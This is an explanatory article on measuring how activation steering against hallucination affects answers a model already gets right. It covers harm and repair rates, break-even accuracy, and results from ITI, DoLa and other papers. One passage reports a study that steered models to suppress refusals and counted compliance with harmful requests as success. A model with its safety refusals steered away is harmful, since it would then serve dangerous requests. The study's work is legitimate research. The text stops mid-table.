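# Testing hallucination steering on inputs the model already gets right

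## Hallucination, steering and the need for control inputs

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting text usually reads well whether or not it is correct. Hallucination is output that is false or that is not supported by the text, image or other source supplied with the request. Steering tries to reduce hallucination by changing the model's internal activations during a run. It requires no retraining and takes less compute than many other remedies.

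Steering acts on a model's good answers as well as its bad ones. If a model gets 90 questions in 100 right, steering can correct at most 10 answers and could damage the other 90. A test of steering therefore needs control inputs, meaning inputs on which the unsteered model's output was already right, and needs to check how steering affects those outputs. This is complicated partly because "right" depends on which sense of hallucination a study uses.

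### Two senses of hallucination

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. As models grew more capable, the word also came to cover factual errors. Some definitions now cover both senses. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, applies the term to credible-looking output that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context.

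*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives an example in which factual truth and faithfulness to the source conflict. A model is asked who holds an office today and is given a passage that names the previous holder. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but false, while the newer name may be true but is not supported by the passage. A study of factual truth would therefore count the copied name as an error and a change to the newer name as a repair. A study of faithfulness would count the copied name as right, put the input among its controls, and treat the same change as harm.

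Abstention (declining to answer, or saying the answer is not known) complicates the count further. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should count as a hallucination. In their audit of papers from five major conferences, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. If steering turns a wrong answer into "I don't know", it removes a false statement without supplying a true one. If it also turns right answers into "I don't know", a study that counts only false statements will miss that loss.

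### Adding a vector to the activations

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to the numbers in it. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, the list has 1,600 entries.

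Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that doing arithmetic on a model's activations can change what it writes. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model processed another prompt. With this addition, the model continued an opening such as "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

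A difference between two prompts carries a good deal that is peculiar to those prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. One of their behaviours was hallucination, for which they had GPT-4 write the questions. In symbols, with N pairs, the steering vector is

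v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

where h(xᵢ⁺) is the activation at the chosen layer for the example that shows the behaviour, and h(xᵢ⁻) the activation for its partner. To steer, one replaces the activation h on a new input by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Its sign sets the direction. Panickssery and colleagues' vector pointed towards hallucination, so a negative α was the one that reduced it. On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinated option an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.42 at a strength of −1 and 0.78 at +1. They kept the strengths modest, because larger ones made the model's free-form text worse.

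The second equation uses the same v and α for every input, whether or not the model was about to be right. An average that falls from 0.54 to 0.42 could reflect a small improvement on every question, or a large improvement on most and a serious loss on a few. The usual checks don't show which of these happened. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that researchers typically look for side effects only after steering, on a small set of hand-picked metrics. Those metrics are mostly averages too.

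### Four possible outcomes

The remedy is to run every input with and without steering and compare the two outputs for each input. Huang's November 2026 review proposes a table for this comparison, with the prompt, evidence, decoding rule and answer key held fixed between runs. Huang intended it for an experiment that nobody had yet run, on models that go wrong in their middle layers and sometimes recover, but the table suits any steering test.

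| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before steering** | n₁₁ (kept) | n₁₀ (harmed) |
| **Wrong before steering** | n₀₁ (repaired) | n₀₀ (still wrong) |

Three quantities follow from the four cells:

- repair rate = n₀₁ / (n₀₁ + n₀₀), the share of initially wrong outputs that steering makes right;
- harm rate = n₁₀ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁), the share of initially right outputs that steering makes wrong;
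- net gain = n₀₁ − n₁₀, which becomes the change in accuracy when divided by the total number of inputs, N.

The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not show whether steering helped. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the same two rates but calls them the "fix rate" and "break rate".

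Steering can probably repair fewer errors than the bottom row suggests, because it adds no new facts and so can hardly supply an answer that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues sorted confident errors by whether rewording the question, or changing the instruction or sampling settings, ever produced the right answer. When they re-tested existing mitigation methods on two models, the methods worked far better on the errors that such changes could correct. The top row has no comparable limit, since a large enough disturbance can spoil any right answer.

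### When steering pays

Let a be the accuracy before steering, so that a = (n₁₁ + n₁₀)/N. The right outputs after steering are those it kept and those it repaired. Steering keeps a share (1 − harm) of the a that were right, and repairs a share of the (1 − a) that were wrong. Hence

new accuracy = a(1 − harm) + (1 − a)·repair

Subtracting a from both sides gives the change:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·repair − a·harm

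Steering raises accuracy only if (1 − a)·repair exceeds a·harm, where a is the model's accuracy without steering. Prakash and colleagues prove the same formula and derive the corollary that, once the model is right more than half the time, a point of harm lowers accuracy more than a point of repair raises it. At 80% accuracy, one point of harm cancels four points of repair. At 90% it cancels nine, and at 99% it cancels ninety-nine.

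Gains and losses balance when the model's initial accuracy equals repair / (repair + harm). A method with those rates raises accuracy if the model starts below that figure and lowers it if the model starts above.

Published figures for self-correction, in which a model reviews its own first answer, show the same effect. Self-correction involves no steering, but the arithmetic is identical. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) tested it on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and made only 3.2% of its right answers wrong, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B-Instruct made 8.3% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama3 gained partly because it corrected more of its wrong answers, 44.9%, but its lower starting accuracy also mattered a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo started above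 the break-even accuracy for its two rates, which is about 88%. With those same rates, a model that started at 71.0% would have gained nearly five points.

The break-even figure also appears when a model corrects itself repeatedly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same formula from the law of total probability and applies it to a single question over repeated rounds. If the repair and harm rates stay constant, the chance of a right answer settles at repair / (repair + harm), regardless of where it started.

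### The same gain from different methods

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Method A corrects 50 of the 200 wrong answers but makes 10 of the 800 right ones wrong, while Method B corrects 140 and makes 100 wrong. Both methods produce a net gain of 40 correct answers, raising accuracy from 80% to 84%, so a benchmark table that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them.

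The two methods are quite different for someone who uses the model. Method A has a harm rate of 1.25%, and method B has one of 12.5%. Under method B, one in eight previously correct answers is now wrong, and the user has no particular reason to look for the new errors, because they fall on questions that the model used to handle well. Method B might still be the better choice if the original errors were far more serious than the new ones, but the net gain alone gives no basis for judging that.

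The tie also depends on the mix of questions. Here is what the formula gives if both methods keep their rates while the starting accuracy varies:

| Accuracy before steering | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 86.6% |

A test set with many hallucinations overstates a method's value for uses where hallucinations are rare, because it contains more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to spoil than ordinary use does. For example, method B scores clearly higher than method A on a test set where half the answers are hallucinations. But on ordinary requests, 95% of which the model already gets right, method B lowers accuracy by more than eight points, while method A changes it very little.

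The result here depends quite a bit on the assumption that the rates stay the same. Correct answers to easy questions may well be harder to spoil than correct answers to difficult ones, in which case method B would lose less than the table indicates. Measuring the harm rate on inputs like those the model will receive in use would test this.

Researchers have good reason to choose hard test sets, because studying errors requires plenty of them. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, used 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, because its difficulty would give them a balance of right and wrong answers for training an error detector. Their seven models scored between 9.6% and 64.1%. In the weakest model's overall accuracy, correcting 1% of its wrong answers would offset spoiling more than 9% of its right ones. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any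 of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength, so there was no gain to overstate. But their measure of success, the correction rate, counts only questions that the model first got wrong, so a method could score well while spoiling any number of right answers.

### Choosing the control inputs

There are two ways to assemble control inputs. One is to select them by outcome, which means running the unsteered model, grading its outputs and keeping the inputs it got right. These inputs form the top row of the table, so they yield the harm rate directly. The list is specific to one model, one wording of each question and one grader, and it will include some answers that were right by luck. Chance changes between runs are a separate problem. Huang's proposal adds the useful rule that cases should be selected from the unsteered run alone, because someone who has already seen the steered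 outputs can unintentionally drop the awkward ones.

The other way is to choose in advance a kind of input for which the proper behaviour is known and which steering should not affect. A method meant to make a model abstain on unanswerable questions also needs to be tested on answerable ones, to catch refusals of questions that the supplied documents do resolve. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for Whisper, a speech-recognition model that sometimes transcribes words from recordings with no speech. The aim was to suppress those false transcriptions while preserving the transcription of genuine speech, which served as the control.

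Choosing controls by outcome and choosing them by design each miss problems that the other can catch. If every question in a benchmark is unanswerable, the only correct outputs are abstentions. Controls chosen by outcome would then all be questions on which the model already abstains, and a vector that made it refuse everything would have a harm rate of zero. Adding answerable questions by design would reveal the problem. However, a designed set usually contains some inputs that the model already gets wrong. If the model answers 70 of 100 answerable questions correctly both before and after steering, its answers may not have changed, or it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. It seems best to choose the kinds of input by design, then sort the inputs within each kind by whether the model got them right before steering.

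However the control inputs are chosen, researchers must keep them separate from the examples used to build the steering vector. The vector is an average over those examples, so adding it moves their activations in a direction they helped define. Tests on the same examples will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from steering.

Using separate questions to build and test a steering vector may not be enough. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social behaviour, with A standing for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They tested them on separate items that shared no situation and behaviour with the building set. With the lettering unchanged, steering moved the score margin towards the intended answer by 4.63 (in log-likelihood). Then they reassigned the letters, so that A stood for "expected",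 B for "taboo" and C for "normal". The letters that had marked the intended answers before the change still gained 3.00, while the intended answers lost 0.33. Much of the vector's effect was therefore a preference for a letter, although on another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning instead. Control inputs in the same format as the building examples could easily miss such a preference, so some of them should have a different format.

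Choosing the layer and strength also requires separate data. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on their held-out questions to find the best one, so they selected their method partly on the same questions they used to test it. Gao and colleagues fixed the vector, layer, position and strength before looking at any of the test formats, which is safer.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which studies hallucination in medical answers, derived its steering directions from a training split and tested them on a held-out 20% of the data. It also compared them with random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero. The zero-strength run is a simple check on the experimental setup, because steering cannot have caused any right answer to turn wrong there. A random-direction test, which uses a random vector of the same size as the steering vector, also estimates how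 many right answers would turn wrong from disturbance alone.

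## How a steering vector changes answers that were already right

A steering vector meant to correct errors also changes outputs that were already correct, partly because it shifts the model's activations in the same way for every input. The directions that represent different behaviours in the model also overlap, so steering along one affects others too.

### The margin of an answer

A model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and in the simplest setting the model writes the token with the highest score. Suppose each answer is a single token. The margin of the right answer, m, is its score minus the highest score among the other tokens. The model answers correctly when m is positive.

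Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified transformer in which the activation h goes straight to the output layer. The scores are then Wh without steering and W(h + αv) with it, where W holds one row of weights for each token. Subtracting the rival's steered score from the right answer's gives

new margin = m + α·s, where s = (w_right − w_rival) · v

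Here w_right and w_rival are the rows of W for the two competing answers, and s is the projection of the steering vector onto the difference between them. The value of s does not depend on whether the model would have answered correctly without steering. If s is negative, steering reduces the margin m, and a right answer turns wrong once α exceeds m/|s|.

Take three questions with invented numbers:

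| Question | Margin before steering | s | Strength at which the answer flips | Margin at α = 1 | Margin at α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | −1.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| B (narrowly right) | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| C (comfortably right) | +5.0 | −0.4 | 12.5 | +4.6 | +4.0 |

At a strength of 1, no answer changes. Between 1.5 and 2, steering makes B wrong but does not yet correct A. At 2.5 it also corrects A, which returns accuracy to its original two out of three, but no strength corrects A while keeping B right.

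B and C receive the same push, and B flips first because its margin is smaller. The order can change when s differs between questions: an answer with a margin of 5 and an s of −4 would flip at 1.25, before B. But if the pushes are roughly similar in size, small margins are the main thing to look for. A control set of very easy questions will probably contain few answers with margins as small as B's, and so give a low harm rate.

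The answer to C stays right throughout, but its margin over the wrong answer falls from 5 to 4. This lowers the odds in its favor from about 148 to 1 (e⁵) to about 55 to 1 (e⁴). If the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the top one, and only these two answers are possible, the chance of the wrong answer rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. A test that always takes the top token would record no change.

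Recording the margins can reveal this weakening. For each input, the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the score difference between two competing tokens with and without steering, then subtracts the unsteered difference from the steered one. It also reports the share of inputs for which the result is negative, meaning that steering pushed the wrong way. B would count in that share at a strength of 1, before its answer flipped.

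The straight-line rule is only an approximation in a real model, because the vector usually enters at a middle layer and later layers transform it before it reaches the output. Two papers give the rule some support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same linear shift for the log-odds between two concepts, assuming that concept directions are nearly at right angles. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, passed steering vectors directly through the output layers of three real models to see which tokens they favoured. The resulting score for the intended token had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that token's probability under steering.

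The approximation should be worst at high strengths, where the best rival may also change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the strength grows. In the limit, all the probability goes to the few tokens that the vector boosts most, whatever the context, so every question would get much the same answer. The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, which is a reason not to use one fixed strength for every input.

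### The geometry of collateral damage

The value of s on a right answer depends partly on how the steering vector v overlaps with directions that the answer relies on. If f is such a direction, adding αv changes the activation's dot product with f by α(f · v), which is zero only if f and v are at right angles. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another.

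In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn this into an optimisation problem. They scale the original activation h, the target direction d and the steered activation x to length 1, and restore the activation's original length afterwards. They require d · x = c, where c is a chosen number that sets how closely x aligns with d. The method looks for the activation that meets this requirement while disturbing other features least.

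For a feature f, the disturbance is f · (x − h). Collateral damage is the average of its square over all the features that steering is supposed to leave alone:

damage = E[(f · (x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ]

The matrix Σ weights the penalty for moving in each direction. If there were only two directions, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a move of 0.2 along the first would have a penalty of 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036, and the same move along the second would have a penalty of 0.004. Plain vector addition doesn't account for this difference.

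Computing Σ exactly would require a list of all the model's features, which nobody has. One substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of candidate features. But this requires training one for every model and layer, and adding up the features one by one doesn't account for those that tend to be active together. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second-moment matrix of the activations, E[h hᵀ], which they estimate from ordinary text. If each activation is a weighted sum of features, this matrix contains both the features' individual contributions and the terms for pairs that occur together. The damage is then the average squared overlap between the change and the model's normal activations.

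This weighting protects the directions that the model uses often and strongly. That seems a sensible default, but a feature needed for only a few rare facts will get little weight, and answers about rare facts may well have thin margins. The formula also doesn't include margins, so two changes with equal damage could flip very different numbers of answers.

The COAST algorithm starts from the result of an older method, Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length. COAST then adjusts the activation in small steps that reduce the damage while keeping the required alignment. If a change of a given size does the same damage in every direction, Slerp's result is already the best one, so both methods give the same result.

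Nguyen and colleagues tested steering on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered refusal, not hallucination, and counted a success when a model complied with a harmful request. To check whether the models kept their other abilities, they measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 examples each, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and similar skills. On Gemma-2-9B, plain addition had lowered performance by 10–20% by the time it succeeded on 30–40% of requests. With COAST, accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered models and was up to 20% higher than with plain addition at the same success rate.

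Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, since Slerp does almost as well. The accuracies of COAST and Slerp, averaged over steering intensities, differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points on any of the four models, and each method was ahead on two. The evidence that the second-moment weighting itself helps is therefore fairly weak so far.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between average damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each benchmark. Such a strong correlation is not very surprising, because the data points are different methods at different strengths, and stronger steering both raises damage and lowers accuracy. The accuracies are also averages, so they do not separate right answers lost from wrong answers corrected.

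### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues measured disturbance inside the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* instead measures how steering changes the text, using 67 behaviours and three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). Several of the behaviours relate to hallucination, including context faithfulness (keeping to the supplied document), evidence boundedness (claiming no more than the evidence supports) and uncertainty disclosure.

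The researchers built a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. A vector counted as valid only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 valid vectors on the three models. They applied each one to 96 prompts at five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent, and drew four outputs at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every output on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

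For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the score as a function of steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts. Each average is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect on behaviour j of steering behaviour i. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 outputs per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control run, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbance alone does not explain the effects. About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or terser.

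Steering two behaviours can have opposite effects on each other. This happened in 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Someone who used the uncertainty-disclosure vector to discourage confident errors could therefore get less thorough answers to questions that the model already handled well.

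This asymmetry limits the usual shortcut of checking the angle between two steering vectors. The angle is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it cannot predict opposite effects. The best version of the shortcut explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured. The measured behaviour alone accounted for 34–49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone accounted for 5–15%. Some behaviours change no matter which behaviour is steered. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity found the largest effects better than the paper's own forecasting method did, but calculating those averages requires steering the model many times first.

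The researchers used only unsteered text to forecast whether a steering vector would increase or decrease each behaviour. For each behaviour, they trained a probe (a simple classifier or scoring rule that reads activations) at a later layer. They also trained a linear map to predict activations at that layer from those at the layer where steering is applied. Passing a steering vector through the map and then the probe gives a predicted effect. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

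That is useful, but two other results in the paper make it less impressive. Plain similarity between vectors got 66–75% of signs right on its own top tenth, and the differences from the new method could be due to chance. The new method's main advantage here is that it also covers behaviours with no working steering vector. The second result is that the new method's top tenth contained only about a fifth of the effects that were actually among the largest. A forecast of this quality can help researchers choose which controls to run first, but it can't replace running them.

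The judge scored behaviours, not correctness, so the matrix gives no harm rate. It does show that an answer can get worse while staying correct. The context-faithfulness vector, the kind one might use against hallucination, had the fifteenth-largest total side effects of the 52 vectors on Gemma-3-4B. The researchers applied it at 2.5 times the highest strength at which they later found the output stayed coherent, which may have inflated that total.

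### Detecting a hallucination without correcting it

The margin model suggests why pushing activations back along a probe's direction may fail to prevent hallucinations, even when the probe predicts them well. A probe can detect hallucinations if right and wrong cases differ along its direction, but steering corrects an answer only if it raises the right answer's score relative to its rival's. If the probe's direction is at right angles to w_right − w_rival, then s is zero and steering along it does nothing, even if the probe is excellent.

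On open questions, a single vector would also have to correct different kinds of error. It might need to favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" in one answer and "1912" over "1915" in the next. A probe has an easier task, because it can rely on something that many errors share, such as the obscurity of the subject. Changing an activation so that the subject looks less obscure does not supply the missing fact.

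Billa found that steering can fail at a layer even when the right answer is recoverable from the model's activations there. The experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," as prompts. By layer 5, a small trained network could recover the right next word for 91% of prompts. The model's own output layer, applied to intermediate activations, recovered none before layer 18. Billa then steered at two layers and divided the gain in the target word's probability by the disturbance to the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. The ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13, the middle layer that people often choose by default.

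A wide separation between contrasting activations doesn't guarantee good steering either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared that separation with steering quality for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship.

Roy and colleagues' steering corrected nothing in 42 combinations of model and steering strength. They took their direction from probes that detected errors, though not especially well. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers added the direction at one layer and one position, just before the answer began. Trying a second layer and random sampling made no difference.

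Their correction rate was zero. Even their best model had about 180 wrong answers, so a substantial disturbance might have been expected to fix one or two by luck. Perhaps the steering was too weak to change many answers, in which case it would have spoiled few right ones. Or perhaps it changed many wrong answers into other wrong answers, and could have spoiled many right ones too. Results for the answers that were already right, which the correction rate leaves out, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

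*Readable but Not Controllable* has better detectors and stricter comparisons. It covers four models and four sets of medical questions, and its probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. The signal was spread across many neurons, since on each model 500 randomly chosen neurons detected hallucinations almost as well as the best selection. Steering the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, which was not a statistically significant difference. Correctness stayed flat as steering strength increased, and targeted steering showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those tests included fewer than 50 hallucinations, so they could have missed a real effect.

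The researchers reported correctness over all the held-out questions together, with no separate figure for those the model first got right. A flat line could mean that steering changed almost no answers, or that it corrected about as many as it made wrong. The first explanation is more likely because the output changed little, but a harm rate, the share of initially right answers that became wrong, would have shown which was true.

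In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change, but they studied missed medical hazards rather than hallucinations. Physicians had labelled 144 of 400 patient cases as hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these and missed 79. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for flagged and missed hazards.

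| Intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Flagged hazards spoiled (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

At a strength of 1, the vector did no better than a random vector. At 10 it had a net gain of 15, although the model still missed 60 hazards. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength. A yes-or-no judgement like this one is probably easier to steer than trivia, because every missed case needs the same correction, a push towards "hazard".

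The same team also steered Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through named medical concepts. Their best setting for hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model, not from targeting hazard-related concepts, and both interventions lost more correct answers than they gained.

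The better result on Qwen warrants caution. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same hazards on which they tested it, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Their keyword-based grader also missed many warnings. A refined version put the unsteered model's detection rate at 73% instead of 45%, so the model had caught a number of the hazards counted as missed. Finally, the count of spoiled answers covers only hazards. It leaves out the 216 harmless cases the model had correctly passed, where a vector that pushes towards "hazard" would be expected to do most of its damage by causing false alarms.

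## Truthfulness steering and the usual evaluation suite

Basu and colleagues counted the answers that steering corrected separately from those it spoiled, which few papers on truthfulness steering do. Most report average scores on a handful of benchmarks, much the same set that Li, Patel and colleagues used in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). That paper's appendix also prints the individual answers, so readers can check what the averages leave out.

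### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. They suspected that the model often represents the truth internally but writes something else, because a probe could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced true ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a probe choosing between true and false would be right about half the time by guessing.

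Their method, ITI, acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Li and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and joined each question to each of its listed true and false answers, which made 5,918 pairs. They recorded every head's activation at the last token of each pair. For each head, they trained a probe on four-fifths of the pairs to tell true answers from false ones and measured its accuracy on the rest. The best probe reached 83.3%, while many did no better than guessing. They then steered only the K heads with the most accurate probes.

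For each chosen head, the direction θ runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. As the model writes each token, ITI replaces the head's activation x with

x′ = x + ασθ

so that α counts standard deviations. A sweep over settings led them to 48 heads and a strength of 15, although mean-difference directions did best at 20 in a later comparison.

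As with an ordinary steering vector, the total shift in each layer is the same for every input. Li and colleagues point out that it could be added permanently to the model's bias terms, with almost no extra computation.

### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, across 38 categories. Its multiple-choice version compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, without having the model write its own. The model gets a question right if a truthful answer has the highest probability.

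In the other version, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models grade it, one for truth and one for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. A model could therefore reach 100% on truth by never answering, so Li and colleagues' main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. They found that the automatic grades slightly overestimated truth and underestimated informativeness compared with human grades.

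| LLaMA-7B | Unsteered | Random direction | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True × informative | 30.5% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| True | 31.6% | 32.3% | 45.1% |
| Multiple choice | 25.7% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| Cross-entropy on web text | 2.16 | 2.19 | 2.41 |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise from 2.16 to 2.41 means the geometric mean of p fell from about 11.5% to 9.0%, so steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

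The random direction barely raised the truth score, which suggests that ITI does more than disturb the model. But the random direction changed the model's predictions on web text far less than ITI did, so the comparison did not test an equally large disturbance.

Multiplying two averages can also mislead. If half of a model's answers were true but uninformative and the other half were informative but false, the product would be 25%, although no answer was both true and informative.

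### What happened to the true answers

The appendix sorts every question by whether its answer was true before and after steering. Li and colleagues give no overall total, but the first 21 categories, with 519 of the 817 questions, add up as follows:

| | True after ITI | False after ITI |
|---|---|---|
| **True before** | 126 | 34 |
| **False before** | 148 | 211 |

ITI has a repair rate of 41% and a harm rate of 21%, meaning it made 21% of the true answers false. It still had a large net gain of 114 because the unsteered model gave so few true answers. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 66%.

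LLaMA's rates may not carry over to a better model. Li and colleagues also built ITI directions for Vicuna, a chat model trained further from LLaMA-7B, and its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. At LLaMA's rates, it would have risen only to about 62%. Since only 11.4% of Vicuna's answers were false after steering, its harm rate was at most 21% and may have been much lower. Part of the gain probably came from giving fewer informative answers, because the combined score implies that their share fell from about 93% to 84%.

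Steering replaced some of LLaMA-7B's truthful answers with false ones. Without steering, the model wrote that there is gravity on the International Space Station, that nobody has shown small doses of MSG to be harmful, and that people with schizophrenia have one personality. With steering, it wrote the opposite each time. When asked how many dragons are left in the world, the unsteered model declined to comment, while the steered model answered about 100,000.

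The repairs also vary in quality. Of the 148, 19 consist of "I have no comment". That is the best available answer to some questions, such as who won the 2032 US presidential election, but for others, such as whether Mexico has a bigger obesity problem than Ireland, it removes the error without answering the question.

The 21% figure is rough because the automatic graders made some clear mistakes. They passed a steered answer that called heroin non-addictive, so that harm was not counted. They also passed the claim that New Zealand has never banned a video game, although the reference answer names two banned games, so that answer was wrongly counted as a repair. They marked "The University of Cape Town" as true before steering and false after it. The appendix run was also more truthful overall than the one in the table of averages (54.5% against 45.1%), so its rates may not apply exactly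 to the headline result.

### A lower truth score and a higher joint score

Abstention can push the truth score and the joint score in opposite directions, as it did in the tests reported in *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). DoLa changes how the model chooses each token but not its activations, so it isn't strictly steering, but its tests overlap a good deal with ITI's.

DoLa relies on the fact that one can apply a model's output layer to its intermediate activations, as Billa did. At each step it calculates next-token probabilities from the final layer and from several earlier ones. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and gives each token the score

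score = log q_final − log q_early

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer and has a fairly high probability throughout the layers, while the probability of "Olympia" grows in the later ones. Subtracting the early-layer score therefore favours "Olympia".

The effect on right answers follows from the margins. If m_final and m_early are the leads in log-probability of the right answer over a rival at the two layers, then

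new margin = m_final − m_early

A right answer can therefore turn wrong if the early layer favoured it more strongly than the final layer does. DoLa guards against this by excluding tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, a safeguard that adding a steering vector lacks. If the right token is more than ten times as likely as every rival, a margin of about 2.3, DoLa's subtraction cannot change the answer.

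On LLaMA-33B, DoLa lowered the share of true answers from 62.5% to 56.4% but raised the joint score from 31.7% to 49.1%. The joint score here cannot be the product of two averages, because 62.5% of 69.0%, the share of informative answers, would be 43.1%. It is evidently the share of answers that were both true and informative. If so, the published figures imply this breakdown:

| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
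|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False but informative | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| False and uninformative | 0.2% | 0.3% |

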